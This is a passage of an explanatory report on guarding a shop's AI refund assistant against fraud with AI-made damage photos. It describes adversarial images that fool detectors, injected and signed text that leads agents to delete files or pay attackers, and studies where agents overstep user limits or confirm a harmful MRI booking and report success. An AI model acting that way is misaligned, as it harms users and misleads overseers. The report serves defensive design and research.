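| One built on CLIP | Others built on CLIP | 77.6% to 95.4% |
| One built on CLIP | Two built on a different kind of network | 3.6% to 5.5% |
| Six of the seven in the study | The one left out | 54.7% to 97.6% |
| All seven | Five recent detectors developed separately | 20.0% to 81.1% |

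A second detector of a different design would protect the shop fairly well against someone who had prepared his picture on one detector, but much less against someone who had prepared it on several. *ARMOR++* (Korgialas, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also found that alterations prepared on some detectors could fool others that had a different architecture and were not used in the preparation.

Eddoubi and colleagues altered both the real and the AI images, pushing the scores of both groups the wrong way, so these percentages aren't the share of fakes that a detector would miss. A fraudster alters only his own picture, so the effect on a shop's detector might be smaller. The alterations at this strength were also measurable, and the researchers don't claim they were invisible to people. Lossy compression can weaken such an attack, and the researchers saved their images without it. A claim form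 that compresses every photo might therefore give some accidental protection, although an attacker could allow for the compression.

The attack extends to commercial products. Eddoubi and colleagues took a fake picture that affected the stock market in 2023 and altered it using a public detector. Sightengine, a commercial service, rated the original as fake with 70 percent confidence and the altered copy as real with 91 percent confidence.

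A detector and an assistant can also fail on the same image. In the safety-filter test from *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, two commercial services for detecting explicit images flagged all the originals with high confidence but classified the altered versions as neutral. The image generators accepted most of those altered files. Altered photos also misled reverse image searches by Google and others, so an assistant that searched the web to check what it saw could find support for its mistake. The common use of CLIP may explain part of this. If the assistant's encoder and the detector represent pictures in similar ways, a change that misleads one is likely to mislead the other.

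None of these experiments combined a watermark detector, a forensic detector and an assistant's own inspection on the same damage photos. Some pairs of these checks may fail more independently than others. A fraudster who strips a watermark by having another model rebuild the picture may leave new traces of generation that a forensic detector could find. He would then need to alter the photo again to hide those traces, and each step could make the photo look worse or undo an earlier one. This is plausible but untested, so the shop still has no number to put in the formula.

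The shop could measure one by taking fakes that had already beaten its first check, including some that a tester had altered to beat it, and finding what share the second check also missed. Testing the second check on ordinary fakes would only give the 10 percent figure again, which is the wrong number to multiply by. If the measured share were high, the money would be better spent on a check that doesn't use the submitted photo, such as asking the customer to send back the broken part.

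## From verdict to action: whose authority is used

The shop loses 60 dollars only when its assistant uses the shop's payment account to act on its verdict that the lamp is broken. Before the refund is issued, the shop's software could check both whether the assistant may issue refunds and whether the evidence justifies paying this refund to this person. If the software checks only the assistant's permission, anyone who can mislead the assistant can get a refund.

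### What agent frameworks check before a payment

In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) examined the public code of three widely used toolkits for building agents: LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent can call, which Mellafe Zuvic calls capability gating. "Capability" here means such a tool, not a token of the kind Hardy proposed. By default, none of the three checks whether a particular call is allowed, given its amount and recipient.

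LangChain looks up the tool the model named, checks that the inputs have the right form, and runs the tool. This check can catch an amount written in words, but not a refund to the wrong account. Stripe's toolkit also limits the kinds of action an agent can take, but its public code passes on whatever amount and customer the model chooses. The audit didn't cover Stripe's own servers, which may check more. Developers can add approval steps to any of the three.

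To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic fed LangChain a call that changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain ran it against a mock payment system. ScopeGate, a program that Mellafe Zuvic proposes as a remedy, blocked the same call. It sits between the model and the tools and allows a call only if:

- the tool is on the operator's list;
- restricted inputs, such as the account or customer, are on an approved list;
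- the amount is a finite number between zero and a fixed ceiling;
- the call comes with a reference number, where the operator requires one, so that the payment system can recognise a repeat.

ScopeGate blocks any other call by default, including one that causes an error. In tests, it blocked 48 prepared attempts to get around it and 29 unauthorised calls from an attacking model that could see why its earlier calls had failed. In a separate test, it allowed all ten legitimate calls. The tests were small and run by the program's author, but they found a bug in an earlier version. That version checked whether the amount was greater than the ceiling, so it let through the special value "not a number", which is never greater than anything.

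The lists and ceilings must come from the operator and never from a model's output, even indirectly. Otherwise, text that misleads the model could also change the rules. Telling the model its limits is a much weaker safeguard. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents 286 tasks with limits that followed from the user's instructions but no software enforced. The agents overstepped in 19.2 percent of 6,864 runs, and more reasoning made almost no difference. They overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5 percent) than under malicious ones (17.6 percent).

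If the shop put ScopeGate in front of its refund tool and loaded the customer's own orders as the approved list, it would get these results:

| Request | Result |
|---|---|
| $600 for a $60 lamp | Blocked by the ceiling |
| A refund to an unknown account | Blocked, because the account isn't on the list |
| A refund on another customer's order | Blocked, because the order isn't on the list |
| A second refund for the same lamp | Blocked if the payment system remembers the reference number |
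| $60 to the customer who bought the lamp, which is intact | Allowed |

The last request passes because everything in the call is correct. To block it, ScopeGate would need an entry recording whether the lamp broke. If the assistant filled in that entry after looking at the photo, the policy would depend on a model's output, which Mellafe Zuvic rules out.

### Passing permission along with the request

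Tymshare's first repair for Hardy's compiler was a new system call that let the compiler "switch hats", choosing between its own authority and the user's each time it opened a file. The operating system would then have refused to open BILL on the user's authority. But some programs needed more than two authorities, and some authorities had nothing to do with files, so the repair became complicated.

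A capability both identifies a file and grants permission to use it, so the compiler doesn't have to choose whose authority to use. It holds one capability for the statistics file, and the user supplies another for the debugging output. A user without access to BILL has no capability for that file to supply, and typing its name doesn't let the compiler write to it.

Miller and colleagues call this property "No Designation Without Authority". Access-list systems can't have it because they store permissions with the resource, so a program must refer to the resource by a separate name, and anyone who learns the name can pass it on. In *Confused deputy* (Karp and Miller, 2026), an online discussion, Karp asked for a formal proof that a capability system can contain a deputy that nobody can confuse. Miller pointed to the argument in *Capability Myths Demolished*, which he called precise but not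 formal. That argument covers deputies that use only capabilities to designate things. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Delegated Authority Evaluations v1.0 Preview* applies the same principle to AI agents and recommends stating explicitly which actions an agent may perform on which resource.

The shop could follow this advice by giving its assistant no general permission to pay. When a customer logs in and opens a claim on an order, ordinary code would create a token that allows one refund for that order, up to the price paid, to the card used for the purchase. The assistant would receive the token with the claim. Even if someone misled the assistant, it couldn't use that token to refund a different order or pay a stranger.

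But the fraudster did buy the lamp, so he would get a token too, and the token can't show whether the lamp is broken. The shop also couldn't limit the assistant to the customer's own permissions, which is how Siu and colleagues say an agent should avoid becoming a confused deputy. No customer has permission to take money from the shop's account, so that limit would block honest refunds too.

### Signed records and an external gate

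In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, Leong (2026) tested the limits of signatures and permission checks. AI models had a tool that deletes files, and an attacker planted text telling them to use it. Two defences operated outside the models. One admitted a record to the model's context only if it had a valid signature. The other allowed a deletion only if the system had already issued a token for it.

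With both defences on, none of the four models carried out an unauthorised deletion through any of the three attack channels. Leong ran 150 trials for each of the 12 combinations of model and channel. Legitimate deletions succeeded at least 99.3 percent of the time. The gate blocks any call without a token whatever the model does, so the absence of unauthorised deletions doesn't show that the models resisted the attack.

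Leong then tested attacks in which a legitimate signer signs text that an attacker wrote. The signature was valid, so the text reached the models, which attempted the requested act in 62 to 100 percent of trials. For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-nano, the gate blocked every attempt because no token existed. For GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1-nano, the gate didn't cover the requested act, which reached the tool in 38 and 100 percent of trials respectively. Leong's October 2026 revision of the paper, which withdrew several claims from the August version, makes clear that nobody bypassed a working gate in these trials. A shop with a gate on its refund tool could have the same gap if its assistant could also issue gift cards without passing the gate.

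The October version includes a test that is closer to the refund case. The system held a valid token for deleting files in one folder, and an attacker wrote a signed record to request a deletion in that folder. The deletion went ahead in 31 of 42 trials, or 74 percent. When the owner really had approved a deletion, it went ahead in 120 of 150 trials, or 80 percent. Some deletions failed because the test cut off long model outputs. With a higher limit, the attacker's deletions went ahead in 36 of 42 trials and the owner's in 144 of 150. The gate could not distinguish the two kinds of request because both were within the token's scope.

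The gate blocked all 83 attempts to delete something outside the folder. In 34 of them, the model named a link that was inside the folder but led out of it. A simpler check that looked only at the name would have allowed all 34. For a payment, the equivalent of the gate's check is to look at the account that will receive the money, not the label someone has given it.

A 60-dollar refund on the fraudster's own order is within scope, as were the deletions that went ahead. A gate would limit him to the price of his lamp, which helps if he would otherwise have taken more, but he would still get the refund.

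### Keeping evidence apart from authority

*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) proposes that a tool's result may count as evidence for a later act but never as a new source of authority. Under this rule, "no watermark found" could support a refund that the shop's policy already allows, but it couldn't authorize one that the policy doesn't allow.

In *Authorization Closure Graph*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a program they built on a similar principle. It records what the user has permitted separately from facts obtained from trusted sources. Suppose a user allows an agent to spend up to $100 on a flight and the current fare is $120. The program has good evidence of the price but no authority to pay it, so it asks the user about the extra $20. If a fact is missing, the program looks it up. If a business rule forbids the purchase, the program blocks it even if the user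 approves it.

The shop benefits from having a third option besides paying and refusing. It can hold a claim that has authority but insufficient evidence until someone supplies the evidence. The program's developers write the rules for how much evidence is enough, and Wang and colleagues assume that the trusted sources are accurate.

In *PRIME*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) enforce such rules on an agent's conclusions. Before the agent begins, their system fixes which combinations of checks would justify each conclusion. A separate program records the results and rejects any conclusion that lacks a complete combination. They tested it on 480 tasks built from public records, such as deciding whether a report of a software flaw is ready for investigation. An agent that could read the requirements but was not forced to follow them reported unjustified conclusions on 26.7 percent of tasks, compared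 with none under PRIME.

The agent sometimes gave up too early when the program refused a conclusion, so PRIME also directs it to checks that might still succeed. On a 100-point scale for justified conclusions, refusal alone scored 30.1. Adding these directions raised the score to 45.5, and letting the program run the remaining checks raised it to 59.2, the maximum possible on those tasks.

The shop could require either a courier's damage report or the return of the lamp for a refund. A photo without a watermark would then not be enough by itself, however confident the assistant was. An honest customer without a courier's report could still return the lamp.

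Khosravi and Huo warn that "Authorization is not truth". If the program works as intended, the remaining risk has two sources:

P(wrong conclusion) ≤ P(the rule is wrong) + P(a recorded result is wrong)

When Gemini repeated its answer about an earlier file, the recorded result was wrong. In the refund fraud with a stripped watermark, the rule was wrong. The detector found no mark and the shop's system recorded that, both correctly, but under the shop's rule, that was sufficient grounds to pay. More accurate recording or stronger signatures would reduce only the risk of a wrong result.

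### When to pay and when to review

Most shops wouldn't demand a courier's report for every broken lamp, so they have to pay some claims on weak evidence. Let P be the chance that a claim is false. If reviewers catch every false claim, the 4-dollar review is cheaper when P × 60 exceeds 4, which means P is above the 6.7 percent break-even point used earlier.

The earlier sections arrived at two estimates of P for a photo in which the tool finds no watermark:

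| Assumption about watermarks | P | Average loss if the shop pays automatically | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody removes them | 5.3% | $3.16 | Pay |
| Fraudsters remove them all | 10% | $6.00 | Review, for $4 |

The tool returns the same answer in both rows, so the assistant can't tell from that answer which row applies.

The rule treats a claim as false if its photo is AI-made and as true otherwise. If four in ten of the AI-made photos came from honest customers who had tidied up a real picture, P would fall from 10 to 6 percent, and the shop should pay automatically. If another 3 percent of all claims used genuine photos of other people's lamps, P would rise to 9 percent.

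The assumption that reviewers catch every false claim matters even more. If they catch only a share c, a review saves 60 × c × P dollars. At P = 10 percent, this exceeds the 4 dollars a review costs only if c is more than two thirds. A reviewer who caught half of the false claims would save the shop 3 dollars for every 4 it spent. A reviewer who only looked at the same photo could easily miss that many, because a well-drawn crack might fool a person too.

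The threshold also depends on the price. At P = 10 percent, review is worthwhile for any refund above 40 dollars, and at 5.3 percent, only for refunds above about 76 dollars. If fraudsters discovered that the shop never reviewed claims below 40 dollars, they would buy cheaper lamps, and P would rise for those claims. Reviewing a random sample of small claims would make this riskier and show the shop whether it was happening.

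Ordinary code should apply the threshold, because an assistant may recognise a reason to stop and go ahead anyway. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that complete tasks on websites. In one case, an agent wrote that booking an MRI scan was dangerous for a patient with a pacemaker, confirmed the booking, and reported success. In at least half of each model's harmful runs, where the study gives a figure, the agent had written down the problem before confirming.

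Explicitly asking the agents whether to proceed or stop reduced harmful confirmations only a little, by 5.3 points without extended reasoning and 11.5 points with it. The agents answered "stop" in 29 to 45 percent of harmful tasks when the crucial fact was on the current page, but in only 2 to 14 percent when they had read it several screens earlier. If a shop leaves any judgement to its assistant at the moment of payment, it should therefore show the assistant the tool's full report again at that point.

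### Asking a person to confirm

Many systems ask the user to approve important actions. In the refund case, the user is the fraudster, who would approve the refund. The approval has to come from the person whose authority the assistant is using, which in that case is someone at the shop. When a buyer's assistant checks a seller's photo and pays from the buyer's account, that person is the buyer.

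What the person sees also matters. In *The Verifiable Action Card*, Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026) studied a web browser that an AI model operates for a user. In one test, the user asked the model to save a bank transfer as a draft, but the page's "Save draft" button sent 5,000 to an attacker. A plain confirmation prompt repeated the button's label and asked for approval.

The researchers' card is more detailed. Trusted code reads the page's underlying form and shows what will actually happen, including the recipient, the amount, and whether these came from the user or the page. The card appears in the browser's own interface, where the web page can't alter it, and "Deny" is the default choice. If the recipient or amount changes after approval, the browser cancels the action.

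They ran 13 attacks and 11 legitimate tasks on five models, with these results over 293 trials:

| Confirmation | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 80% |
| Plain prompt | 72% | 77% |
| Detailed card | 0% | 78% |

A program following fixed rules played the user. With the plain prompt, it refused only if the description contained an alarming verb that wasn't in the task. With the card, it refused whenever the card marked the act as high risk. Irshad and colleagues attribute the whole difference in results between the prompts to the quality of the information, but the simulated user also followed a stricter rule when it had the card. The zero therefore shows that the system flagged or cancelled every attack that got as far as a harmful act. It doesn't measure how many people would heed the warning, which Irshad and colleagues say would need a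 study with human participants.

People who check an agent's work can miss its errors and still feel confident. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced defects without any visible sign. Participants who missed defects were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of a defect but misread it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With it, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but they weren't meaningfully more accurate. Neither study involved refunds, but given their results, it is risky for a shop to assume that its reviewers catch two thirds of false claims without testing the reviewers.

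Even a fully attentive reviewer would get little help from the detailed card in the refund case, because it would correctly show a 60-dollar refund to the payment card used to buy the lamp, on an order that exists. Unlike the attacks in the study, which disguised the act itself, the refund fraud disguises the reason for it. Irshad and colleagues acknowledge that their detailed card doesn't stop an agent from being misled by what it reads.

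A card for the shop's reviewer would need to include the evidence as well as the payment. It could read: "Refund $60 on this order. The photo appears to show a crack. The tool found no Google watermark, which doesn't show that the photo is genuine. No other evidence supports the claim." Ordinary code should fill in the tool's result, as with the signed answer record.

### Reversible acts and spending limits

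In interviews and a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners cared about whether they could undo an agent's action and work out afterwards what had happened. Being able to undo a payment also changes the shop's decision rule. If it could recover half the money it wrongly paid out, a false claim would cost it 30 dollars instead of 60. At P = 10 percent, the average loss would be 3 dollars, so automatic payment would be cheaper than review.

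A shop could make refunds easier to reverse by issuing store credit at first, or by holding the payment for a few days while the customer returns the lamp. Both make honest customers wait for their money. A platform can remove a false "AI-made" label more easily than a shop can recover a payment, but it can't reach everyone who has already seen the label. It could queue the post for review before labelling it, at least when the label would seriously damage someone.

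Spending limits contain losses that the shop can't reverse. ScopeGate's ceiling applies to each call, so a thousand false claims for 60 dollars would all pass under a ceiling of 100, and the shop also needs a limit on the total. If it capped automatic refunds at 1,500 dollars a day, fraudsters could take at most 25 payments of 60 dollars before the remaining claims went to reviewers. They could also use up the cap to delay honest customers. A limit for each customer would help, although someone with many accounts could get around it.

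The shop should also be able to stop payments immediately. Miller and colleagues describe how to do this with capabilities. The assistant can reach the payment account only through a small intermediary program that forwards its requests, and the shop can turn that program off. Once it does, the assistant's permission no longer works, and neither do any copies the assistant has given to other programs.

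### Appeals for people wrongly flagged

The pay-or-review rule counts only the shop's losses. If the shop wrongly refuses an honest customer, it keeps 60 dollars, so the rule gives it no reason to correct this. The customer bears the cost, and the shop notices the mistake only if the customer complains or goes elsewhere.

In the batch of 10,000 photos where nobody removed a watermark, the tool flagged about 500 AI-made photos and nine genuine ones. Reviewing all 509 would cost $2,036. Refusing them automatically would deprive nine honest customers of a total of $540. With an appeal process, the shop would review only the claims of people who objected. If all nine honest customers and 100 of the fraudsters appealed, the reviews would cost $436. The honest customers would get their money if they knew they could appeal and could prove their case.

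This works only if false alarms are rare. The detector system with a GPT-5 judge from the previous section flagged 18 percent of unfamiliar genuine images. At that rate, the shop would automatically refuse 1,620 of its 9,000 honest customers and withhold $97,200 from them. Many might not appeal over $60. A shop using such a detector should therefore have a person review its alarms before refusing anyone.

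An appeal also needs evidence that the original check didn't use, because running the same detector on the same photo will usually produce the same false alarm. The shop could accept the original camera file, a short video of the lamp from several angles, or the lamp itself. It can say which of these would settle the claim without revealing the detector's score. An honest customer with a broken lamp can usually supply one of them, while the fraudster would have to fake more evidence or break his lamp.

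Someone wrongly flagged on a platform may not know there is anything to appeal. If a rival adds an AI watermark to a copy of a photographer's picture and reports the copy, the platform communicates with the rival, and the photographer may learn of the label only from other people. The platform would have to find and notify the person who first posted the picture, and let that person submit the original for comparison with the copy the tool checked.
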